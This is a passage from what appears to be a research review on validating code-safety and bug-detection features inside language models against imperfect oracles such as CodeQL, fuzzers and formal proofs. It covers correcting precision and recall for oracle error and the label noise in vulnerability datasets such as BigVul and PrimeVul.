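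An analyzer may also lack a suitable query. Morkonda and colleagues looked for 12 kinds of weakness in 567 Python programs written by seven models. CodeQL found no instances of six kinds. Its queries did not cover three of these, but they did cover the other three, including SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. When the researchers used GPT-4o to look for the same six kinds, it reported 436 weaknesses, including 51 SQL injections. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but it is unlikely that all 436 reports were false.

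Published counts of CodeQL's coverage don't help much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QLCoder*, put it at 64 CWEs, citing the folder of Java queries, while Shahid and colleagues put it at 804 CWE categories. A test depends on whether CodeQL has a query for the specific weakness and language, and whether that query finds known examples.

### How often static analyzers are wrong

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, August 2025) tested SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code on ten C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, hardcoded passwords and outdated libraries. The projects were tiny, at 3,145 to 5,317 characters each. The researchers checked each report by hand against the known vulnerabilities. The F1 scores, calculated for each project and then averaged, were 0.260 for SonarQube, 0.386 for CodeQL and 0.546 for Snyk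 Code.

These averages make the tools look worse than they were, because a project with no correct reports scores zero, and a project with one vulnerability counts as much as a project with 13. Adding up the reports from all ten projects separates false alarms from misses:

| Tool | Reports | Correct reports | Precision | Recall | F1 from totals | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% | 0.33 | 0.260 |
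| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.386 |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.546 |

On these projects the alarms were mostly right, but SonarQube and CodeQL missed at least two thirds of the vulnerabilities. Three language models (GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) had mean F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80, so a static analyzer is not necessarily more accurate than a model acting as judge. Its advantage as an oracle is that it is independent of the model under study. This is clearest for CodeQL, whose rules anyone can read, and less clear for Snyk Code, which uses machine learning.

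*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides a larger test on model-written code. One reviewer labeled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke. A second reviewer independently checked 108 of them, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). CodeQL had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34. Semgrep, an analyzer that matches patterns in source code, had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54.

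Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. Yet nearly half of its alarms were wrong and it missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs, errors that cancelled out in the total. A feature that fires on the same share of programs as an oracle could likewise be firing on the wrong ones.

Vulnerabilities from real projects are harder to find. Wang and colleagues tested CodeQL's standard queries on 130 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Java projects, and the queries detected 20.0% of them. They counted a vulnerability as detected if at least one reported path passed through code that the fix later changed. On average, 5.5% of the reported paths passed through such code, though some of the others may have been real flaws that nobody had recorded.

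The same researchers had a language-model agent write a new CodeQL query for each vulnerability, using its public description and its repair. These queries detected 80.0% of the vulnerabilities with the same CodeQL engine, so most of the original misses came from the rules. Because the agent had seen each repair, this result is little evidence of how well CodeQL finds unknown flaws, but a researcher testing a feature on known flaws could use such queries as the oracle.

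Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) report the worst figures in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half from before a security repair and half from after one. CodeQL's 2026 release raised an alarm in 20.7% of the vulnerable snapshots and 21.3% of the repaired ones. The AUROC, based on the number of alarms, was 0.497, no better than chance. F1 was 0.29, and flagging the same share of snapshots at random would have scored 0.30. The 2021 release had an F1 of 0.12, and later releases scored higher only because they flagged more snapshots of both kinds.

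This result does not mean that CodeQL's alarms are random, because Tang and colleagues counted any security alarm in any file that the repair touched. A large file can contain several weaknesses, and a repair may remove only one. For instance, in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL gave the same overflow warning before and after a repair that dealt with an empty header. Of the 39 CodeQL alarms the researchers examined in the projects where scores had dropped most, only 6 were on a line that the repair had changed. Tests of features should therefore count an alarm only if both its rule and its location match the labelled flaw.

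A tool that reports no problems may not have examined the code properly. In one study, Semgrep reported success on every run, but 79% of the runs produced messages about code it could not parse or rules that timed out.

Error rates vary too much between these studies to simply apply one to a new test set. The programming language also makes a large difference. Cicalese and colleagues gave three models the same tasks in three languages, and CodeQL flagged about 41% of the Python programs, 9% of the Java and under 1% of the C. They attribute the gap to differences in the languages and in the programs' complexity. The choice of queries may also matter, since Shahid and colleagues ran a larger set of CodeQL queries on C and C++ code from other models and found 37 kinds of weakness.

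Researchers can measure a static analyzer's errors directly by running the code it checks. In *ARQ*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) generated small C and C++ programs, including nearly identical pairs, and compared their run-time behaviour with CodeQL's verdicts. They used the misses and false alarms to improve 12 official queries. The same approach could supply the oracle error rates needed to correct a feature's precision and recall.

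### Do analyzers agree with each other?

Analyzers usually report quite different defects, which they wouldn't do if they made few mistakes. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) found that 92.6% of the lines reported by the checker Gosec, and 63.5% of those reported by Snyk Code, were reported by no other tool. CodeQL made far fewer reports, and other tools confirmed 81.7% of them.

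*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, a 2026 experience report, shows an extreme trade-off between false alarms and misses. Several analyzers together made over 160,000 reports on one codebase, most of them from IKOS, while two others, Cppcheck and Infer, found no bugs. Even IKOS missed a memory leak that Clang-tidy detected.

Static analyzers disagree partly because they check for different things. *How Well Do SAST Tools Work Across Languages?* (2026) counted 3,428 reports from SonarQube and 160 from Semgrep, but most of the SonarQube reports were about code quality. For security in Python, SonarQube made 34 reports and the specialised tool Bandit made 641. A test of an "unsafe code" feature should therefore use only the analyzers' security rules, or it will count untidy code as unsafe.

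Requiring two tools to agree improves precision a little. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, counting only programs that both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged gave a precision of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for CodeQL alone, while recall fell from 0.34 to 0.30. But analyzers with similar rules can make the same mistakes, so a second one adds little independent evidence. In the Go study, three tools flagged five places that a fourth did not, and four of the five were irrelevant to security because they were in mock or example code.

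### Fuzzers and sanitizers

A fuzzer needs a harness, a short piece of code that passes each generated input to the function under test. The fuzzer saves any input that triggers an error, and anyone can rerun it, so a fuzzer's alarm is much stronger evidence than a static analyzer's.

The main exception is a faulty harness. The fuzzer libFuzzer supplies a block of bytes and its length, usually without a zero byte at the end. If the harness passes such a block straight to `copy_string`, `strlen` reads past the end and the sanitizer reports an error, even in the corrected version. The error is real, but the harness caused it by passing something that is not a C string.

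A fuzzing run that reports no errors shows only that no input tried so far caused an error the sanitizer can detect. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) tested 13 fuzzers on 112 publicly known bugs that other researchers had put back into newer versions of seven open-source programs. They ran each fuzzer ten times for 48 hours. Together the fuzzers found 43 bugs, or 38%. The best one, AFL++, found 37, so the other twelve added only six. Markers built into the programs recorded every time a bug occurred, so these figures assume a perfect sanitizer.

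Some of the missed bugs were in code that no input reached. Others were in code that the fuzzers reached, but only a rare combination of values would trigger them. One bug occurs only on 32-bit computers, and the experiment used 64-bit ones. A fuzzer with an ordinary sanitizer also cannot detect a wrong result or an SQL injection, because the program keeps running normally.

Hassler and colleagues ran five static analyzers on the same programs. They first matched reports to bugs automatically, counting a bug as found if an analyzer reported a similar kind of weakness in the function containing the bug. CodeQL found 31 bugs, and the five tools together found 40. They then read the 424 reports in the affected functions to see whether a reviewer could identify the actual bug from them. CodeQL's total fell to 8 and the combined total to 12. Automatic matching had overstated the number of bugs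 found more than threefold, and it could inflate the agreement between a feature and an analyzer in the same way.

### Formal proofs

Measuring a feature's precision reliably also requires programs that certainly lack the defect. Only a formal proof can show this with any generality, because it covers every input within stated bounds, as CBMC's proof for the corrected `copy_string` does.

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A function without overflows may still return the wrong text or leak a password. The assumptions can also be wrong, and if they contradict each other, the tool can prove anything. For example, if the setup requires a string to be both shorter than 5 characters and longer than 10, no input meets both conditions, so even a buggy function passes. Running the same setup on a version with a known bug is a simple way to catch this. Proof attempts can also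 run out of time or memory before reaching a verdict.

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now do much of this work, so it is more realistic to assemble a large set of programs that provably lack a particular defect.

### Which oracle suits which label

No single oracle can test "unsafe code" as a whole, so a researcher has to divide it into specific weaknesses first. For narrower labels the choice is clearer:

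| Label | Most suitable oracle | What it needs | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Syntax error" | The parser of a compiler or interpreter | The complete file and the right version of the language | Treating a cut-off file as faulty code |
| "Type error" | A type checker | Declared types and installed libraries | Rejecting code that would run without failing |
| "Wrong result" | A test suite | Expected results for varied and awkward inputs | Passing code that fails on an untested input |
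| "Memory error" | A fuzzer with a sanitizer to confirm errors; a bounded proof to confirm their absence | A correct harness; realistic bounds and assumptions | Fuzzer: missing errors on inputs it never tries. Proof: relying on a false assumption |
| "Injection flaw" | A data-flow query for that exact flaw, with a working attack to confirm each alarm | A full list of sources, sinks and barriers | Missing an unlisted source, or ignoring a home-made check |

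## How are precision and recall computed when the oracle itself errs?

When a "buffer overflow" feature fires on a function and CodeQL reports nothing, the comparison counts a false alarm against the feature, even if the overflow is real and CodeQL missed it. Treating the oracle as always right therefore gives only apparent precision and recall, which can be well below the true figures or above them. A short formula recovers the true figures if the feature and the oracle make their mistakes independently, but they often don't. Other, simpler decisions would also change the figures even if the oracle were perfect.

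### From tokens to one score per function

A researcher has to decide what counts as one case: a token, a line, a function or a program. The oracle limits the choice. A test suite, for instance, can't be used to measure precision by line. The choice also changes the result. If a feature fires on two lines of a faulty function and only one of those lines is faulty, its precision is 50% by line and 100% by function.

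*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists four ways to pool token activations into one score. These methods can rank the same functions differently. For example, suppose two functions each have 100 tokens. In function A, the activation is 8 on one token in the middle and 0 elsewhere. In function B, it is 0.5 on every token.

| Pooling rule | Function A | Function B |
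|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest mean over four neighbouring tokens | 2 | 0.5 |

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, average activations over a model's whole response because CodeQL returns one verdict per response. Averaging suits a property of the whole program better than a single small bug, such as a missing `+ 1`, whose signal it would nearly erase. Tahimic and Cheng read their features at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so those features can at most predict an error.

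Published comparisons of the rules give mixed results. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns detecting statements that a model has made up, the highest value beat the mean for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the highest value did worse than the last token in every case. The researchers attribute this to having fitted each direction at the last token and then applied it to all the others. An SAE learns from activations throughout the text, so this concern applies less to SAE features. The best rule can also vary within one study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for detecting environmental content, and the highest value best for social and governance content. It is safest to compare the rules on data kept apart from the final test.

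The highest-value rule also favours long functions. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 5,000, it will fire somewhere in 1% of 50-token functions but in almost 10% of 500-token functions. Long functions also have more places for bugs to occur, so a feature could agree with an oracle through length alone. Any such test should include function length among its baselines.

Precision and recall also depend on the activation threshold above which a feature counts as firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, sets this threshold at zero. For Claude's features, strong activations matched the labels much better than weak ones, so a zero threshold can make precision look poor. Choosing a higher threshold requires separate data, and Tahimic and Cheng set aside 10% of their problems to choose theirs.

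### Matching a reported line to tokens

Many analyzers can save their reports in SARIF, a standard file format. Gnieciak and Szandala's sample SARIF report places an SQL injection at line 27, columns 17 to 66. A researcher can convert these positions to character offsets and mark every token that overlaps them. Static analyzers have an advantage over language model judges in locating defects, because all three models that Gnieciak and Szandala tested reported defects at the wrong line or column.

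Even when an oracle reports an exact location, a feature for the error may activate elsewhere. In the faulty `copy_string`, CodeQL reports the allocation on the second line, but the overflow only becomes certain at the `strcpy` call on the third, as the `memcpy` version showed. A feature that tracked the overflow perfectly would activate just after the tokens CodeQL marks and on none of them, so its apparent token-level precision and recall would both be zero.

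One remedy is to accept a firing anywhere from the start of the reported region to the end of the function. This longer window also includes more accidental firings, so the researcher should count how often the feature fires in the same window of the corrected function.

### What a score means at a given base rate

If a feature has recall $r$ and fires on a share $f$ of clean functions, its precision at base rate $p$ is

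$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to a feature with a recall of 0.60 and a false-firing rate of 0.02, and adds three summary scores.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged | Matthews correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 77% | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 23% | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

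The fourth column gives the baseline, which is the F1 of a rule that flags every function. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. On balanced data, the feature's F1 of 0.74 is only slightly above the baseline. At a base rate of 10%, the feature's F1 falls to 0.67 but is far above the baseline.

Choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 makes this worse. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) considered a classifier whose output is unrelated to the true labels. If $a$ cases are positive, a fraction $p$ of the total, and the classifier flags $c$ cases, its expected F1 is $2cp/(a+c)$. This rises with $c$, so tuning a useless feature's threshold for F1 leads to flagging every case. AUROC reveals that such a feature is useless, because it is about 0.5 at any base rate. Tahimic and Cheng's best error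 feature has an F1 of 0.821 but an AUROC of only about 0.6, so its F1 means little without the baseline.

F1 also ignores the clean functions on which the feature is rightly silent. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, compare two sets of results, each with 5 hits, 5 false alarms and 5 misses. One has 5 correct silences and the other has 85. F1 is 0.5 for both, although the first is no better than chance. They prefer the Matthews correlation, which uses all four counts (true and false positives and negatives):

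$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 0 for the first set and 0.44 for the second. The choice of metric affects real conclusions. Yao and Shepperd replaced F1 with the Matthews correlation in 4,017 comparisons between methods, drawn from eight studies of software defect prediction, and 23% changed direction.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance: $\kappa = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$. It is common in studies of human raters. However, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reviews long-standing complaints that kappa shifts with the base rate, and *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* recommends against using it to evaluate classifiers. The table supports the complaint about base rates and also shows that the Matthews correlation, which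 Yao and Shepperd call unbiased, falls from 0.65 to 0.36 for the same feature. Both measures are zero when agreement is at chance level, whereas F1 has no fixed value for chance, but neither allows a fair comparison between test sets with different base rates.

Average precision, which Puri and colleagues call purity, has a chance level equal to the base rate, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, points out. In the guide's simulated example with a rare positive class, AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32. Average precision is more informative for someone who would have to inspect every alarm, but it isn't better in general. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, can unduly favour improvements in groups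 where positives are common. In a test set that mixes languages, a feature could gain most by improving on the language that the oracle flags most often. Readers can work out most other metrics from the four counts, the base rate and AUROC.

### Ten thousand functions and a faulty oracle

In this example, 1,000 of 10,000 functions are faulty, and the feature is the one from the table. The oracle flags half of the faulty functions and 5% of the clean ones. The last two rows give the number of functions that both the feature and the oracle flag, under two assumptions about their errors.

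| | Faulty (1,000) | Clean (9,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| Oracle flags | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| Both, if errors are independent | 300 | 9 | 309 |
| Both, if they follow the same cues | 490 | 160 | 650 |

The feature's true precision is 600 out of 780, or 76.9%, and its true recall is 60%.

Independence here means that the oracle is equally likely to flag a faulty function whether or not the feature fires on it, and that the same holds for clean functions. Of the functions on which the feature fires, the oracle would then flag half of the 600 faulty ones and 5% of the 180 clean ones, or 309 in total. Apparent precision is 309/780, or 39.6%, and apparent recall is 309/950, or 32.5%. Both are little more than half the true values. Of the 471 firings that count as false alarms, 300 are on faulty functions. Even a feature that fires on exactly the 1,000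 faulty functions would have an apparent precision of only 50%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) reports the same effect in a classifier of particles, where many apparent mistakes were correct classifications of mislabeled particles.

Now suppose that the feature and the oracle both react to a bare `strlen` inside `malloc`. They will tend to flag the same faulty functions and raise the same false alarms. If their flags overlap on 650 functions, apparent precision is 83.3% and apparent recall 68.4%, both above the true values, although the feature and the oracle are exactly as accurate as before. A good feature may therefore get a low agreement score, and shared errors may partly account for a high one.

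### Correcting for independent errors

If the oracle's error rates are known, algebra can remove the distortion in the independent case. Let $\pi$ be the feature's true precision, $S$ the oracle's recall and $F$ its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. Among the functions on which the feature fires, a share $\pi$ are faulty and the oracle flags $S$ of those. The rest are clean and it flags $F$ of them. Apparent precision $A$ is the sum:

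$$A = \pi S + (1 - \pi) F$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{A - F}{S - F} = \frac{\text{apparent precision} - \text{oracle false-alarm rate}}{\text{oracle recall} + \text{oracle specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.396 − 0.05)/(0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.769, the true precision. The same formula converts the oracle's overall flagging rate of 9.5% into the true base rate of 10%. So 600 of the 780 firings are on faulty functions. There are 1,000 faulty functions, so recall is 60%.

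Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a cell test seemed to detect 65% of cases when judged against an imperfect biopsy, and 89% after a correction of this type.

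The denominator measures how much better the oracle is than chance. As it approaches zero, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this problem for language-model judges. Some analyzers are too weak for any correction. In Tang, Zhang and Cai's snapshots, CodeQL flagged slightly more repaired versions than vulnerable ones, so the denominator would be −0.006.

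The formula is unreliable when defects are rare, even with a better oracle. If only 100 of the 10,000 functions were faulty, the oracle above would flag about 545 functions, and the formula would subtract 500 as expected false alarms. The remaining 45 is only about twice the random variation in the total, which is about 23 either way. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, estimated recall sometimes exceeded 1 when the base rate was below 10%, and the average estimate exceeded five trillion when it was 1%.

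The error rates must also use the same unit as the counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that check automated agents, warns against combining a recall measured per type of defect with a flagging rate measured per turn of conversation. The equivalent mistake for code would be to apply an analyzer's recall per recorded vulnerability to single functions. In one of the study's batches, the judge flagged nothing, so the formula returned zero defects or fewer, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

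### When errors are shared

For the 650 shared functions, the formula gives (0.833 − 0.05)/0.45, an impossible precision of 174%. If the errors are independent, apparent precision is a weighted average of the oracle's recall and its false-alarm rate, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is 50% here. An apparent precision clearly above the oracle's recall means that the errors overlap or that the recall was measured wrongly.

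With a smaller overlap, there is no such warning. If the feature and the oracle shared 360 functions instead of 309, the corrected precision would be a plausible 91%, but the true figure would still be 77%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested two correction methods on tests with correlated errors, and both failed.

Latent-class models try to do without known error rates. They treat the truth as hidden and estimate it from the pattern of answers that several tests give. With independent errors, the probability of one pattern of answers $t_1, \dots, t_n$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) is

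$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = p \prod_i S_i^{t_i}(1-S_i)^{1-t_i} + (1-p) \prod_i F_i^{t_i}(1-F_i)^{1-t_i},$$

where the first term covers faulty functions and the second clean ones. Three tests, say the feature, CodeQL and a fuzzer, have eight possible patterns. Their frequencies supply seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns: the base rate, three recalls and three false-alarm rates. If every pair of tests may also share errors on faulty and on clean functions, there are six more unknowns, and the data can no longer determine the answer. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gets around this for a cancer test with added assumptions, such as that cancer records contain no false positives. A fuzzer whose crashes someone has confirmed would justify a similar assumption.

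Checking a latent class model's fit doesn't reliably reveal which tests have correlated errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which had correlated errors. A model that assumed independence overestimated their recall, with a median bias of 9 percentage points. Standard checks identified the correct pair in only 10–12% of the datasets and wrongly picked the two independent tests in 50–65%. A later simulation by Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, got much better estimates when the model included the right dependencies from the start.

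So the choice of tools matters more than the statistics. A fuzzer checks a feature more independently than CodeQL does, because variable names or a suspicious-looking call can't mislead it. Some dependence may remain, because a bug that only rare inputs trigger may be hard for the feature, CodeQL and the fuzzer to detect. The hidden class is also just whatever best explains the tools' results, so if they all react to `strcpy`, it may be "uses `strcpy`" rather than "overflows". Still, according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, even a model that wrongly assumes independence does much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

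### What a hand-checked sample adds

People can estimate precision without the oracle by checking a random sample themselves. In the example, they could draw 200 of the 780 functions on which the feature fires and read them carefully or run them to determine which are faulty. They would find about 154, which gives an estimated precision of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 82%. Errors shared by the feature and CodeQL do not affect this estimate. The sample must be random, because picking the most interesting disagreements would bias the result.

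Recall is harder to estimate because the missed functions are scattered among the 9,220 on which the feature does not fire. A sample of 300 of these would contain about 13 faulty functions. That scales up to about 400 missed functions, with an interval of about 235 to 670. Recall could then be between 47% and 72%, even if the number of correct firings were known exactly.

The oracle can still make the hand-checked sample go further. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, starts from the hand labels and adjusts them for an unrepresentative draw:

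$$\text{estimate} = \text{hand-checked rate} + \lambda\,(\text{oracle rate overall} - \text{oracle rate in the sample}).$$

The factor $\lambda$ is chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose 75% of the 200 sampled firings are faulty, and the oracle flags 43% of the sample but only 39.6% of all 780 firings. The sample probably contains too many faulty functions, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate drops to 73.3%. Shared errors don't bias this method, because the hand labels come from the feature's own firings. However, every new feature needs a new hand-labeled sample, whereas the simple correction can reuse the same error rates for many features if independence holds.

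### Confidence intervals

An uncorrected precision is a simple proportion, and the Wilson interval that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues use works well for it. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

A precision of 75% that rests on 12 correct firings out of 16 has an interval from 51% to 90%.

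The oracle's error rates are also estimates, which makes the corrected precision less certain. If those rates were known exactly, the corrected 77% in the example would have an interval of about 69% to 85%. If they were estimated from 100 faulty and 100 clean functions checked by hand, the interval would be about 60% to nearly 100%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes both kinds of uncertainty in its estimate of how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, with a language model as the imperfect judge. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new values for the judge's error rates before applying the correction. The spread of the results gives the interval. The researchers drew whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent. For code, the same reasoning suggests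 drawing whole projects.

### The best of many features

None of these intervals accounts for the chance that a feature scores well only because many were searched, which was already a concern with Claude's "unsafe code" feature. If 10,000 features score 50 faulty and 50 clean functions at random, the best will typically have an AUROC of about 0.72. With 500 functions of each kind, the best will still reach about 0.57. Both would drop to 0.5 on new functions.

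Tahimic and Cheng guarded against this by selecting features on 50% of their problems and analysing them on another 40%. They searched hundreds of thousands of SAE units across all 26 layers of the model for those whose activations differed most between correct and incorrect solutions. The selected features had t-statistics (differences in units of their standard error) of 5.1 for correct code and 5.7 for incorrect code. A search this large weakens that evidence, which would be overwhelming for a feature named in advance. Among 400,000 features unrelated to correctness, with normally distributed t-statistics, the largest is typically about 4.7 and exceeds 5.1 in roughly 7% of searches, so the evidence for these features has to come from the held-out problems.

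Yan and Yao trained a classifier on each of a model's 32 layers with 80% of their data and compared the layers on the remaining 20%. The best layer's accuracy is slightly too high because they used the same 20% to choose it, but a high score by chance is far less likely among 32 similar layers than among a million SAE units.

A researcher selecting many features can limit the share that match the property only by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies that relate to the other features as the originals do but have no connection of their own to the property. A feature is selected only if it predicts the property clearly better than its copy does. The study tested 512 features of a small model for their connection to the sentiment of texts, not to code.

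Held-out data and knockoffs protect against chance agreement, but not against systematic errors in the oracle. A search for the feature that agrees best with CodeQL favours features that share CodeQL's errors. In the example, a perfect overflow feature would have an apparent precision of 50%, so the search would instead select the feature that responds to the same cues as the oracle and scores 83%. Held-out functions would give the same result because CodeQL applies the same rules to them. The final test therefore needs hand-checked labels or an oracle that works differently from the one used in the search.

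## How should the test set of programs be built?

To measure a feature's precision and recall, a researcher needs programs whose defects are known. Security researchers have built many collections of such programs, mostly to train and test vulnerability detectors. These collections commonly contain many wrong labels, and their defective programs often differ from the correct ones in ways unrelated to the defect, such as length.

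### Where the labels come from

The main sources of labelled code differ in what fixes the label:

- Planted flaws: the author writes the flaw on purpose, so the label is nearly certain. Juliet, a US government suite, has over 60,000 small C and C++ test cases of this kind. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, object that synthetic code lacks the complexity of real vulnerabilities. Juliet's faulty functions also have names ending in `bad`, and comments mark the "POTENTIAL FLAW".
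- Mutation: a person or a tool makes a small change to a working program, such as `<` to `<=`. Some changes have no effect, so a test must confirm that the new version fails. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used 162 bugs that other researchers had inserted into solutions to programming exercises.
- Bug fixes with failing tests: a test fails before the repair and passes after it. Defects4J contains 835 such bugs from 17 Java projects, of which 488 affect a single function.
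- Security-fix commits: a commit is a recorded set of changes to a project. If a commit repairs a known vulnerability, the dataset labels the old versions of the functions it changed as vulnerable. BigVul has 10,900 such functions and DiverseVul 18,945.
- Fuzzer crashes: ARVO rebuilds old versions of programs in which Google's fuzzing service found a crash, and replays the crashing input before and after the repair. The evidence is strong, but it covers only flaws that a fuzzer can find.
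- Model-written code: a static analyzer labels a model's output, as CodeQL did for the 9,342 pairs of programs that Yan and Yao collected. A test on such data measures agreement with the analyzer, including its mistakes.

Security-fix commits supply most of the real vulnerabilities, and their labels are the least reliable.

### How many "vulnerable" functions are vulnerable?

A repair often changes functions that had nothing wrong with them. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a commit to the compression library zstd that changed four functions, all of which BigVul labels vulnerable. In three of them, the commit only added debugging messages. The fourth, before the fix, wrote one byte past the end of a buffer.

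Three groups have measured how often the label "vulnerable" is right. Ding and colleagues combined their own readings of 50 functions per dataset with figures from an earlier study. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, had two researchers read 100 functions from each of three datasets. Zhang and Chen tested all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul by having a Claude agent rebuild the old programs and try to trigger the flaws.

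| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Confirmed by Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% | Not tested |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | Not tested | 92% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because the audit left 16% of the BigVul functions and 34% of the DiverseVul functions unresolved. To reject a label, the agent had to show that the disputed code had run under a suitable attack and explain from the source code why no error followed. Two of the researchers checked 581 decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts. In every dataset, they agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations and at least 92% of the rejections.

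Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset in response to these problems. They merged four older collections, removed copies, and kept a function only if the commit changed no other function or the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 other functions. When they trained the code model StarCoder2 on BigVul, its F1 was 68% on BigVul's test set and 3% on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 18%. Some of the drop between the two test sets comes from the change of data and a lower base rate of vulnerable functions, so it doesn't measure label noise alone.

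Zhang and Chen came closer to isolating the effect of the labels by rescoring trained detectors on corrected data. On BigVul, the precision of the LineVul detector fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.960. A feature tested on the original labels could therefore look twice as precise as it is, and its AUROC would not reveal the error.

Their corrected release merges the three datasets and contains 15,890 distinct vulnerable functions among 537,591. It is the best available starting point for testing security features in C and C++, because each confirmed flaw comes with an input or test program that triggers it. Other successors to PrimeVul are larger or include more context, but do not confirm flaws by running the code. MegaVul has 17,380 vulnerabilities from 992 repositories, according to *Data and Context Matter* (2025), which introduces another dataset,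 VulGate.

### What a single function leaves out

Even a correct label may describe something that the function's text doesn't show. Risse and colleagues found 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample, and judged that none could be recognised without further context. One function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by its argument `num_splits`, which crashes the program if the value is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. `copy_string` is unusual because it overflows for every valid string.

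A feature's failure to activate on such a function is therefore weak evidence against the feature. The flaw may even be missing from the dataset's copy of the code. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the invalid memory access is in the missing part.

One remedy is to supply the callers and type definitions that make the error visible. JitVul, which *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses alongside PrimeVul, has 879 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code with such context. For a feature test, the context must come before the function, because a model's activations depend only on earlier text.

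### Right for the wrong reason

A confound is a property that tends to accompany the defect in the test set but isn't part of the defect. Length is the most obvious one, because a feature has more chances to fire in a long function. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's training data average 1,508 tokens, while the other functions average 342.

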